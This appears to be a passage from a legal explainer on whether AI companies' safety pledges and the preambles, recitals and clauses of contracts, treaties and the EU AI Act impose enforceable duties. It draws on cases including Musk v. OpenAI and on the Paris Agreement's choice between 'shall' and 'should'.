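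This distinction is harsh on lenders, and not every court has followed it. Later in 1989 Andrew Rogers, a judge in New South Wales, held that an Australian company was bound by a letter stating that it was "our practice to ensure" that an affiliate could meet its obligations. He thought the English approach gave too much weight to fine points of wording and too little to the letter's commercial purpose.

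Rogers had a point, since a bank does not normally bargain for a letter merely to learn what its customer's parent company thinks that day. But his argument depends on a bargain. Someone who reads a safety framework on a website has not negotiated for any sentence in it, so "our policy is to test for these risks before release" would probably fail as a promise to that reader in Sydney as well as in London. The reader can still say that the statement had to be true when the company published it. If the company had no such policy at the time, the complaint is about deception, which consumer and securities law address.

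### Agreements to keep negotiating

AI companies and governments often announce that they will work out the details later, for example by developing shared testing standards. Whether such an announcement can create any duty depends partly on whether a US or European court hears the dispute.

The leading American case is *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune*, which Judge Pierre Leval decided in New York in 1987. In 1982 Tribune, a newspaper company, signed a commitment letter with Teachers, a pension and insurance company, for a $76 million loan connected with the sale of the Daily News Building. The letter referred to a "binding agreement" but left the final documents for later. Interest rates then fell, making the loan unattractive to Tribune, and Tribune refused to continue unless Teachers accepted a condition about accounting treatment that was not in the letter.

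Leval described two ways in which a preliminary agreement can bind. If the parties have settled every term and only want a more formal document, they are bound to the deal even if nobody draws up that document. If they have settled the main terms and committed themselves to negotiating the rest in good faith, they are not bound to complete the deal, which can still fail over an honest disagreement. But neither side may walk away for no reason or insist on conditions that contradict what they have agreed. Leval put the Tribune letter in this second group and found that Tribune had broken its duty to negotiate.

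He also warned against finding such commitments too easily, because parties need to be able to negotiate without being trapped. He weighed evidence including the wording, the number of open terms, whether either side had begun to perform, and how people in that trade usually make binding deals. In a 2009 case between IDT and Tyco, New York's highest court said it did not find rigid types useful, though it did not reject the federal courts' reasoning.

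English law is stricter. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the Miles family were selling a photographic processing business and told the Walford brothers that they would stop negotiating with anyone else if the Walfords' bank confirmed they had the money. The bank confirmed this, but the family sold to another buyer. The House of Lords held that the family had not broken any contract.

Lord Ackner reasoned that each side in a negotiation may pursue its own interest and withdraw at any time, for any reason. A judge could not decide whether a party had a "proper reason" to withdraw without taking that freedom away. He concluded that "a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content". An agreement to agree also fails, because a court cannot enforce terms the parties have not yet chosen. The promise not to deal with others might have been enforceable for a fixed period, but it had no end date. The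 Walfords recovered only £700, for misrepresentation.

English judges have relaxed this rule slightly where the parties set out a procedure. In 2014 the High Court treated a clause requiring four weeks of friendly discussions before arbitration as enforceable, because the parties had a complete contract and the discussions had a time limit. This exception would not help enforce a typical AI pledge. If several companies announced that they would agree on a common testing standard and one left the talks, the others would have no claim in England. In New York they might have one, but only if they showed that the announcement was meant to be binding, and a press release is poor evidence of that.

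### Reliance without a contract

American courts sometimes enforce a promise for which nobody gave anything in return. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a promise can bind if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy, for instance by awarding what the person lost by relying on the promise instead of what they expected to gain.

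English promissory estoppel is narrower. It can stop someone, such as a landlord who agreed to accept less rent, from going back on a promise not to insist on existing legal rights. But the Court of Appeal has held since *Combe v Combe* in 1951 that it does not create a new right to sue, so somebody who relied on an English company's safety pledge could not use the doctrine to enforce it.

Even in the United States, the doctrine has done little for people who relied on corporate announcements. Two disputes over factory closures are probably the best guide, because communities, unlike banks, rarely get a signed agreement. In 1979 US Steel announced that it would close its works in Youngstown, Ohio. Managers had repeatedly told the workers that the plants would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers had stayed and tried to raise output. A federal appeals court ruled against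 the workers in 1980 because the assurance depended on profitability, and the plants had not been profitable by the company's measure.

The other dispute looks more like an AI pledge, because the company made its statements to a public authority. The township of Ypsilanti, in Michigan, gave General Motors tax relief for investment in its Willow Run plant. When the company decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay, finding that it had promised jobs to get the relief. The state's court of appeals reversed the order in 1993. It reasoned that companies seeking tax relief always talk up the jobs they will bring, and that the township should not have taken this for a promise.

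A person who wants to rely on an AI company's public pledge faces these difficulties and must also show a loss. The township could count jobs and tax revenue, but it is much harder to say what an ordinary reader of a safety framework did differently because of it. A business would have a far better case if it chose one AI supplier over another because of a specific published commitment and told the supplier so.

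### The "founding agreement" in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested many of these rules on a promise about AI. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others, and gave it about $38 million. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court over what he called the "Founding Agreement". By this he meant an understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and make its technology open source unless safety required otherwise. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August.

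No single document contained the agreement, so Musk relied on the founding papers and years of emails. The federal judge who heard the case described the emails in Gonzalez Rogers (2026), *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders had written that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". In September 2017, during an argument over a possible for-profit arm, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

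Altman's reply shows that an apparent assurance can fall short of a promise. Musk had asked for a commitment, and Altman replied with a statement of enthusiasm, which under the *Kleinwort Benson* approach would only have to be true when he made it. The following January, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its "best to remain a non-profit", which is also less than a promise to remain one.

At a hearing in February 2025, Musk's lawyer said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, replied that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake", Fortune (2025) reported. In March she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She noted that apart from the emails there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions, according to Courthouse News, and called the merits a "toss-up". Firstpost's *Elon Musk fails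 to stop OpenAI's transition to for-profit business* quotes her as writing that it was "debatable" whether the emails and social media posts were enough to create a contract or a charitable trust.

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected the argument that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 added up to an express contract, meaning one stated in words. But she let Musk continue with a claim for an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from how people behave. This was a modest success for Musk, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

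Musk dropped his implied contract claim in October 2025, after the judge required him to narrow his claims. He chose instead to pursue unjust enrichment, the claim that a defendant unfairly kept a benefit at the plaintiff's expense. The implied contract claim therefore never went to a jury, and no court decided whether the founding agreement was a contract. Musk also had to concede that, without the contract claim, he could not pursue his claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had interfered with his contract.

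Musk's main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. Under California law, such a trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and some indication that the donor intended to create a trust. OpenAI argued that Musk had made gifts for its general purposes, which do not create a trust. Musk answered that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and stay a non-profit. The 2026 order left that disagreement for trial. The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had no standing, holding that a donor who attaches conditions can sue to enforce them.

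A charitable trust claim avoids some of the problems of contract, since a trust does not require the charity to give the donor anything in return. It also carried more serious consequences for OpenAI, because the judge indicated in 2025 that she would lean towards stopping its for-profit company from leaving the non-profit's control if the donations had created a trust (Fortune, 2025). But the claim requires that someone gave property for a stated purpose, so it does not help a person who only read a company's pledge.

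The judge also allowed a fraud claim to go forward. In California, a promise made with no intention of keeping it counts as a false statement of fact. The evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a type of for-profit company). Private notes like these rarely become public without a lawsuit.

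A claim based on OpenAI's public statements had failed much earlier, in the 2025 ruling. Musk argued that OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement, which promised to benefit humanity without the need for a financial return, was false advertising. The judge dismissed the claim because Musk could not have relied on the announcement. By his own account he had agreed to fund the project that June, and he had helped write the text.

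The trial began in spring 2026 and ended on 18 May. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims as untimely (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had argued that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023. But Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit company in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

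Musk complained that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" (The American Bazaar) and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult for him. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing one in late May and that his antitrust claims could still lead to a second trial phase. Ninth Circuit appeals often take a year or more. Unless Musk's succeeds, no court will rule on whether OpenAI's founders made him a binding promise.

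The time limit for suing matters for AI pledges generally because a company seldom abandons a promise in one announcement. It may add an exception one year and rename the policy the next, and the time limit can start running well before anyone is sure the promise is broken.

### Who is the other party to a pledge made at a government event?

Musk knew the promises were made to him because the emails were addressed to him. But when executives announce safety commitments alongside a president or prime minister, the other party to any contract could be the government, the other companies or the public.

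The government is the obvious candidate for the other party, but it has usually given nothing in exchange. A venue and some publicity are unlikely to count unless the companies bargained for them. The case for a contract would be stronger if the government had promised something specific in return, such as a permit or a purchase. In the United States, a contract binds the federal government only if the official who made it had actual authority to do so. Unusually, the president himself signed the accord of September 2026, which makes it easier to name the other party. But his signature does not supply an exchange, and his phrase "morally binding" leaves doubt about whether the parties intended to create a contract.

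Even if such a pledge were a contract with the government, ordinary people normally could not sue to enforce it. American courts treat them as incidental beneficiaries of government contracts unless the terms show otherwise. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug manufacturers under their pricing agreements with the federal government for overcharging its clinics, even though the agreements existed to keep prices down for such clinics. English law has been a little more open since 1999. It lets outsiders enforce a contract term that purports to benefit a group they belong to, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it.

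The public as a direct party runs into the problem with safety frameworks described above, that nobody has asked its members to do anything.

That leaves the other companies. Promises can be consideration for each other, so if one developer promises outside audits because its rivals promise the same, each might be able to sue the rest. A Victorian yacht race shows how companies could form such a contract without negotiating directly. In 1894 the *Satanita* hit and sank Lord Dunraven's yacht *Valkyrie* at a regatta on the Clyde. Each owner had separately written to the club's secretary, agreeing to follow the racing rules, which made a yacht that broke them liable for "all damages". The *Satanita*'s owner argued that a statute capped his liability at a much smaller sum. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897) the House of Lords held that the owners had made a contract with each other by entering the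 race on those terms, and that he had to pay in full.

AI companies that sign the same pledge at the same ceremony are a bit like those yacht owners, except that the owners had to accept the rules in order to race, and the rules fixed what an owner would owe for breaking them. A government that wanted a pledge to bind its signatories to one another could copy both features, for example by giving access to public computing only to companies that accept the rules and specifying what a company must pay for breaking them.

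## Step two: what weight do preambles and recitals carry?

Once a reader knows that a document is a treaty, a contract or a law, the next step is to check where in it the promise appears. Drafters of AI safety texts often put their most ambitious sentences in the preamble or recitals, where they describe the risks that worry them and what they hope to achieve. Courts use this text to interpret the operative clauses but seldom treat it as a source of duties.

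One reason for the rule against enforcing preambles is that negotiators rely on it. A government or company will often accept a sentence in a preamble that it would refuse in an article. A court that enforced the sentence would give the other side a commitment it had failed to get in negotiation. Still, the parties agreed to the preamble too, and it is often the best evidence of why they wanted the rest.

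Legal systems differ mainly in when a judge may consult preambles and recitals. Some allow this from the start, and others only after the judge finds the operative clause unclear.

### Treaties

Under Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter gives a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 31(2) includes the preamble in that context, so an interpreter can use it without first finding an ambiguity. The preamble is also the usual place to look for the treaty's purpose.

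A preamble is not a list of duties. In the *South West Africa* cases of 1966, the International Court of Justice described the preamble of the UN Charter as the moral and political basis for the provisions that follow it, but added that such considerations are not in themselves rules of law.

Sometimes a preamble does not even help with interpretation, because its aims conflict, as in the 1946 whaling convention. The convention's members later set commercial catch limits at zero, but Article VIII still let a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used such permits to run a large whaling programme in the Antarctic, and Australia sued Japan in 2010.

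In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia and Japan could both quote the whaling convention's preamble. It refers to safeguarding whales "for future generations", but also to the larger catches that recovering stocks would allow and to the "orderly development of the whaling industry". Australia emphasised conservation and wanted a narrow reading of Article VIII, while Japan emphasised sustainable exploitation and the freedom to hunt whales under customary law. The International Court of Justice took the preamble into account and concluded that "neither a restrictive nor an expansive interpretation" of the article was justified.

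In his dissent in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, Judge Mohamed Bennouna (2014) wrote that the Court had to take account of the preamble's objectives and could not simply reject both readings. He was right that the Court had to consider the preamble, but the majority had done so and found that it favoured neither side. The Court ruled against Japan, by 12 votes to 4, on the operative words. It found that the programme's design, including the number of whales it aimed to kill, was not reasonable for its stated research goals, so the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research".

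Preambles about AI often state two aims that can favor different sides. Recital 1 of the EU AI Act, for example, includes both a high level of protection against harm and support for innovation, so a regulator and a company could each cite it.

Governments can give a preambular principle firmer footing by moving it into a treaty's articles. The Martens clause first appeared in the preamble of an 1899 convention on the laws of war. Under it, people in situations the treaty does not cover remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. In 1977 governments put a version into Article 1 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so under that protocol it can't be dismissed as only part of a preamble. Lawyers still argue about what the clause requires, and campaigners against autonomous weapons now rely on it.

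### EU legislation

EU lawmakers must give reasons for the laws they pass, which they do in numbered recitals before the articles. Under drafting guidelines that the EU institutions agreed in 1998, recitals should not contain rules, so drafters write "should" in recitals and "shall" in articles.

One of the leading cases on recitals involved a German meat company, Casa, which received public aid in the 1970s for storing beef. A general regulation from 1968 required the meat to come from animals slaughtered no more than six days before storage. Several temporary regulations extended the limit to ten days. A 1976 regulation did not, but a recital in its German version described changing the time limit as appropriate. Casa had stored some of its meat after the sixth day, and the German authorities sought repayment.

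In *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that the six-day limit applied. It wrote that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The court also noted that the recital was missing from every other language version, which further weakened Casa's argument.

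Nine years later, a government tried to use a recital to escape a rule in a case before the same court. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often need Caesarean delivery. A directive barred member states from restricting the semen of pure-bred bulls that had passed official tests in another member state, as these had in Belgium. But according to a recital, breeders had to avoid "any impairment of the pedigree", and bulls had to be free from hereditary defects. The Swedish court asked whether the recital allowed national exceptions.

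In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the judges ruled that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions. They saw no real conflict between the two, because the lawmakers had chosen the system of tests to keep defects out.

Recitals carry more weight in practice than these statements suggest. In *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009), passengers who had arrived about 25 hours late claimed compensation under the EU's air passenger regulation. Its articles provided compensation for cancelled flights, but for delayed flights they provided only help such as meals and, after five hours, a refund. The Court of Justice granted compensation for delays of three hours or more. It relied partly on a recital that mentioned long delays alongside cancellations when dealing with the airlines' main defence, and partly on the regulation's purpose and the principle of equal treatment.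 Airlines complained that the judges had rewritten the law, and the complaint has some merit. The case suggests that a recital can help to extend a rule if the articles do not clearly exclude the result and other arguments support it.

### Contracts

In *Ex parte Dawes* (1886), the English judge Lord Esher stated three rules that courts in several countries still use.

| Recital | Operative clause | Which prevails |
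| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Ambiguous | The recital |
| Ambiguous | Clear | The operative clause |
| Clear | Clear, but inconsistent with the recital | The operative clause |

If both are ambiguous, the rules give no answer and a judge has to look at the contract as a whole and its background.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit applied the rules in *Wilson v. Towers* (1932). A Maryland power company bought electricity from the railroad that owned all its shares. In the recitals, both companies wished the railroad to go on supplying "all of the electrical energy" that the power company used and sold. In the operative clause, the power company agreed to take whatever amount it "may desire". After both companies went into receivership, bondholders with an interest in the railroad's income argued that the power company had to buy all its electricity from the railroad. The court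 held that "desire" was clear and did not mean "need", so the recitals could not change its meaning.

A more recent dispute concerned a condition that appeared only in a recital. In 1987 the government of Saint Lucia leased 1,337 acres to a company, River Dorée, to turn into a modern farm. Under recital E, the company could buy the land for ten East Caribbean dollars after ten years if it had satisfactorily carried out the lease and its development programme. Clause 9(9) gave the company an option to buy after ten years without that condition. When River Dorée tried to buy, the government replied that the company had not carried out the programme. Two judges in Saint Lucia read the condition into the clause.

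The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, disagreed in *The Attorney General v River Dorée Holdings Limited* (2017). It accepted that a recital can inform the meaning of a clause, but only if the two can be read consistently, and "no ambiguity can be created from a mere recital". The lease also contained an option to renew that expressly depended on satisfactory performance, so the drafters knew how to write such a condition. The government was still protected, because it could end the lease for breach before a sale, and the company risked forfeiting the land if it neglected the programme afterwards.

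A reader can easily mistake a recital for a binding condition in a contract for access to an AI model. Suppose a recital describes the customer deploying the model after a safety review, but the access clause lets the customer deploy it once they have paid. The developer probably cannot use the lack of a review as a reason to refuse access to a customer who has paid.

Courts elsewhere reach similar results. In Australia, a recital cannot cut down clear operative words even if the recital is equally clear, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Do Contract Recitals have any legal effect* (2025), a law firm's summary of a 2009 judgment. In *Las Animas Consolidated Canal Co. v. Hinderlider* (1937), a Colorado dispute between canal companies, the judges refused to let a recital modify the paragraph they considered the soul of the agreement. Recitals can help when the operative words are doubtful.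 Section 1068 of the California Civil Code allows their use in interpreting a doubtful grant, and Daily Journal's *Contract recitals* describes an Illinois court using one to interpret a disputed salary provision.

English judges also accept that a recital can occasionally contain a binding promise, particularly where the body of the contract has an obvious gap. A&O Shearman's *Recitals to a contract* explains why this argument failed for Toomey Motors in its case against Chevrolet. The recital stated the agreement's general purpose and was followed by detailed terms, so the judge would not derive specific duties from it, though he suggested in passing that recitals might support an overall duty to act in good faith. It would be similarly difficult to derive specific duties from a recital about "the shared aim of safe AI".

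### Recitals that record an agreed fact

A recital can matter a great deal even if it contains no promise. If the parties agree in a recital that something is true and contract on that basis, a legal rule called estoppel may stop either of them from denying it later.

In the English case *Carpenter v Buller* (1841), the court considered recitals that make "a distinct statement of a particular fact". If the contract refers to such a recital, a party bound by the contract cannot deny that fact in a lawsuit between the parties on that contract. In a lawsuit about something else, the recital is only evidence.

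The parties can even agree on a fact that both know to be false. Benjamin Marrache, a lawyer in Gibraltar, transferred an apartment to a company that his wife almost wholly owned. He acknowledged in the deed that he had received £499,950, although the company had paid nothing. After he went bankrupt, the trustee of his estate demanded the money. In *Prime Sight Limited v Edgar Charles Lavarello* (2013), the Privy Council set aside an order winding up the company, because the company had substantial grounds for arguing that the deed prevented the trustee from denying payment. The acknowledgement was in clause 1 rather than a recital, but the judges treated estoppel by recital as part of the same law.

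A recital does not always stop a party from denying what it states. In *Greer v Kettle*, decided in the 1930s, a company had guaranteed a loan under an agreement with a recital that 275,000 shares secured the loan, but the shares had never been validly issued. The House of Lords read the recital as the lender's statement alone, so the guarantor could show that the security did not exist, and escaped liability. Fraud, illegality or misrepresentation also defeats an estoppel. The law is less certain when both sides knew that the recital was false. The Advocate (2021), a Canadian legal magazine, notes that critics thought *Prime Sight* had overlooked a passage in *Greer*, and that the Privy Council later declined to decide whether they were right.

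The useful recitals in AI agreements record particular facts. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model under a contract with the recital "the parties agree that the developer evaluated version 3 under the protocol in Schedule 2". In the body, the developer promises to repeat "the evaluation" after every update. If the developer later argues that it never evaluated version 3 and so has nothing to repeat, the hospital can hold it to the recital. A recital that the developer "is committed to rigorous evaluation" would not help the hospital in this way, because it does not record a particular fact.

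### Incorporation clauses

The parties can also agree to make their recitals binding. Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2020), a Scottish law firm, advises drafters who want this to incorporate the recitals expressly in the definitions or interpretation section. A typical clause is "the recitals form part of this agreement". Some contracts instead include a clause that the recitals are for information only.

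The technique also works in treaties, usually for annexes. The catch limits that Japan broke were in a schedule to the whaling convention, not in its articles. They bound Japan because Article I makes the schedule "an integral part" of the convention.

Incorporating a recital makes it a term of the contract but doesn't change its wording. If the recital says that the parties "share a commitment to responsible AI", a judge still could not tell what would breach it, and the same words would be just as unclear in an operative clause. Incorporation makes a recital that the supplier "tests each model for cyber risks before release" much more valuable to the customer, who would still have to show that it was meant as a promise and not as a description.

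### Statutes and constitutions

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court had to interpret the opening phrase of a single sentence. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution begins "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", then protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". Dick Heller wanted to keep a handgun at home in Washington, which had banned nearly all handguns. The city argued that the right covered only service in a militia.

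Heller won by 5 votes to 4. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called the militia phrase the prefatory clause and the rest the operative clause. He interpreted the operative clause first, concluded that it protected an individual right, and then checked that this fitted the stated purpose. He wrote that a prefatory clause can resolve an ambiguity but otherwise "does not limit or expand the scope of the operative clause".

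In his Heller dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens objected to the order in which the majority had read the Second Amendment. He started with the militia phrase and, in light of it, read "keep and bear Arms" as concerning military service. Both he and Justice Scalia, who wrote for the majority, accepted that a preface can clarify an unclear text. But Scalia decided whether the text was unclear before giving the preface any weight, so the preface had little effect on his reading. American AI bills often open with legislative findings about catastrophic risk, and a judge who follows Scalia's order will consider those findings only after interpreting the operative provisions.

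Constitutional preambles have occasionally had full legal force. In July 1971 France's Constitutional Council struck down part of a law that would have let officials delay the registration of associations. It based the decision on the preamble to the 1958 constitution, which refers to older declarations of rights. Those declarations have bound French legislators ever since.

### A worked example from the EU AI Act

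The EU AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles. Recital 114 and Article 55 both concern the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as having "systemic risk". The recital goes further than the article on several points.

| Subject | Recital 114 | Article 55(1) | Can the regulator demand it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | The same, using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | Yes |
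| Timing | "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" | No date | Probably, once the model is on the market |
| Testers | "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" | Not mentioned | Not on the strength of the recital |
| Continuing measures | Examples such as governance processes and monitoring after release | A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | The result, but not each example |

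The European Commission regulates these models through its AI Office. Suppose a developer first tests a model a month after releasing it and argues that Article 55 sets no deadline. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55(1)(b) requires the developer to mitigate risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, and that it is hard to mitigate the risks of a release that has already happened. The recital confirms this reading, which the article already supports, and *Casa* allows recitals to be used in this way.

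The developer's best reply is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. That exemption probably stops the Commission from citing recital 114 to order tests on an unreleased model. It is a much weaker defence after release, when the Commission would be asking whether the model had gone through the evaluation the Act requires.

If a developer has tested its model thoroughly with its own staff, the Commission cannot use recital 114 to require testing by an independent firm. Article 55 does not require independent testing, and under *Nilsson* a recital cannot override the articles. An argument modelled on *Sturgeon* would also be weak, because the recital allows internal testing as an alternative and adds "as appropriate".

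The Commission would do better to rely on the articles themselves. If outside testing became normal practice among leading developers, it could argue that purely internal evaluation no longer reflects "the state of the art". Under Article 92 it can also evaluate a model itself in certain circumstances and appoint independent experts to do so. And a developer that does use outside testers has to describe the arrangements in its technical documentation, under Annex XI, which Article 53 makes compulsory. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers outside evaluators in more detail, but signing it is voluntary.)

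The continuing measures are easier to judge. A developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can reject a programme that fails to do so. But it cannot reject an effective programme merely because the developer chose methods other than the recital's examples.

### Checks to make

1. **Location.** Find the line where the opening text ends, such as "have agreed as follows" in a treaty or "have adopted this Regulation" in an EU law. If the promise stands before that line, search the body for its main nouns and verbs. A matching clause is the one to rely on, and any words missing from it are probably not duties.
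2. **Incorporation clause.** Look in the definitions, interpretation and final clauses for a sentence that makes the recitals or annexes part of the agreement, or one that excludes them.
3. **Ambiguity in the body.** Read the operative clause alone and ask whether it has two reasonable meanings on the point in dispute. If it does, the opening text may decide between them. In a treaty or an EU law, read the opening text as context even if the clause seems clear.
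4. **Agreed facts.** Mark any recital in a contract that records a specific fact, such as a completed test, a model version or a date. Then check whether both parties adopted the statement or only one made it, and whether an operative clause depends on it.

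## Step three: does the clause impose a duty?

A sentence in the body of a treaty or contract can still impose no duty. Whether it does depends on who must act, the verb, the act required, the time allowed, and any qualifiers, which are words that loosen a duty, such as "as appropriate". The Paris Agreement on climate change is a good text to practise on. Its negotiators came to accept that the agreement as a whole would be a treaty, so they argued over the verbs in individual clauses.

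Under Article 4, governments submit national climate plans. The table grades two sentences from Article 4.2 and one from Article 4.4.

| Part | Article 4.2, on writing plans | Article 4.2, on carrying them out | Article 4.4, on richer countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | "Each Party" | "Parties" | "Developed country Parties" |
| Verb | "shall" | "shall" | "should" |
| Act | "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive plans | "pursue domestic mitigation measures" | "continue taking the lead" with economy-wide emission targets |
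| Time | Every five years, under Article 4.9 | None | None |
| Qualifier | None | "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of the plans | None |
| Grade | Duty to produce a plan | Duty to try | Recommendation |

Article 4.4 is the most specific of the three about cutting emissions, since anyone can check whether a country has an economy-wide target. But it is the only one that imposes no duty, because it uses "should" instead of "shall".

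### The last-minute correction

On the last day of the Paris climate conference in December 2015, the French hosts presented a final text for delegates to accept or reject. Article 4.4 used "shall" for developed countries' economy-wide targets. President Barack Obama intended to join without a Senate vote, so the American delegation could not accept a new duty to set such targets.

Lavanya Rajamani, who was on the UN climate secretariat's drafting and advisory team at the talks, describes in *The 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) how "shall" became "should". The text was take-it-or-leave-it, and changing one important word could have reopened negotiation of the rest. After hurried conversations in the hall and high-level talks outside it, the secretariat declared "shall" a typographical error and replaced it with "should".

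Daniel Bodansky, an American law professor who once coordinated climate policy at the State Department, treats the word "shall" as a real mistake in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016), because it turned a provision that negotiators meant to be non-binding into a duty. In a comment under *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* (2015), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he wrote that the correction made little practical difference except that Obama would be able to join the agreement.

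He was probably right about emissions, because each government chooses its own target. But the episode is strong evidence of how government lawyers read these verbs. If a document uses both "shall" and "should", a reader can usually assume that the drafters chose each on purpose.

### Subject and verb

Bodansky and Rajamani both consider a clause's subject as well as its verb. "Each Party" puts the duty on every government individually, while "Parties" can mean each of them or all of them together. Some clauses don't name who must act. Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement provides that "Support shall be provided to developing country Parties", and a country that receives nothing cannot tell from this sentence which government failed to meet its obligation. "Advanced models shall be tested before release" similarly leaves open whether the developer, the distributor or a regulator must do the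 testing.

"Shall" normally signals a duty, "should" and "encourage" signal a recommendation, and "may" gives permission. "Recognize" and "acknowledge" only record an opinion, as in Article 7.2 of the Paris Agreement, where the parties "recognize" that adapting to a warmer climate is a global challenge. Rajamani calls such sentences "non-obligations". They are unusual in the body of a treaty, but some governments needed the reassurance before they would accept the rest of the agreement.

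Readers disagree most about "will". Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each new national plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Rajamani read this as a strong expectation but not a duty, partly because the negotiators had considered "shall" and rejected it. Bodansky lists "will" among the verbs that parties use to state goals or expectations. The International Court of Justice has since read the sentence as more demanding than either scholar did.

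### The act and its timing

"Shall" creates a duty only if it comes with an act that someone could fail to perform. Iran learned this when it sued the United States over the US Navy's destruction of several Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. Their 1955 treaty on trade and consular relations let either country take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice, so Iran had to find an article that the attacks could have breached. One article it cited was Article I, which reads "There shall be firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between the two countries.

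In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (1996), Iran relied on Article I of the two countries' 1955 friendship treaty, which says "there shall be firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between them. Iran argued that this imposed obligations, including the ordinary rules against the use of force. The United States called it a "statement of aspiration" that "contains no standards". The International Court of Justice decided that Article I set an objective, which could help to interpret the other articles but could not support a claim by itself. The rest of the treaty dealt with matters such as taxes, customs duties and consuls. Some friendship treaties specify what friendship requires, such as consultation if war breaks out, but this one did not. Neither country had relied on Article I in court before, even when the United States sued over the hostages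 in its Tehran embassy.

Iran had more success with Article X, under which "there shall be freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two territories. The verb is the same, and the article does not name anyone who must act either. But a judge can tell whether somebody has obstructed trade, and destroying oil equipment was capable of doing that. The Court let this part of the case go forward. (Iran lost it in 2003, because the Court found that the attacks had not affected oil trade between the two countries.)

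A duty without a date is harder to enforce, because the promisor can always say it is still working on it. In contracts, courts usually fill the gap with a reasonable time. In a treaty, the date may be in another document, and then it matters whether the clause refers to that document. Article 4.9 of the Paris Agreement requires a new climate plan every five years "in accordance with" the decision by which the conference adopted the agreement. That decision set a deadline of nine to twelve months before the relevant annual summit. Conference decisions do not usually bind governments, but Bodansky concludes that this deadline does, because Article 4.9 refers to the decision. The same decision also set a two-year limit for progress reports. Article 13 only requires governments to report "regularly" and does not refer to the decision, so in Bodansky's view the two-year limit at most helps to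 interpret that word.

The next deadline for climate plans fell in February 2025, and only about a dozen of the nearly 200 parties met it. The others breached a clear duty and faced no consequences.

### Conduct and result

An obligation of result is a duty to achieve a stated outcome, while an obligation of conduct is a duty to try with due care. The distinction comes from French civil law. A surgeon must treat a patient carefully but does not promise a cure, whereas a courier who loses a parcel has broken the contract even if he drove carefully.

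The European Union wanted the Paris Agreement to require countries to "implement" their plans, which would have been an obligation of conduct. China, India and the United States had already rejected a requirement to "achieve" the plans, which would have been an obligation of result, and the American delegation thought "implement" was too close to "achieve". The negotiators compromised on a duty to "pursue" measures "with the aim of achieving" the plans' objectives.

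A duty to try can be demanding. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. The judges said that states do not have to succeed in preventing a genocide, but must use the means reasonably available to them. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces but could not show that it had tried to use that influence.

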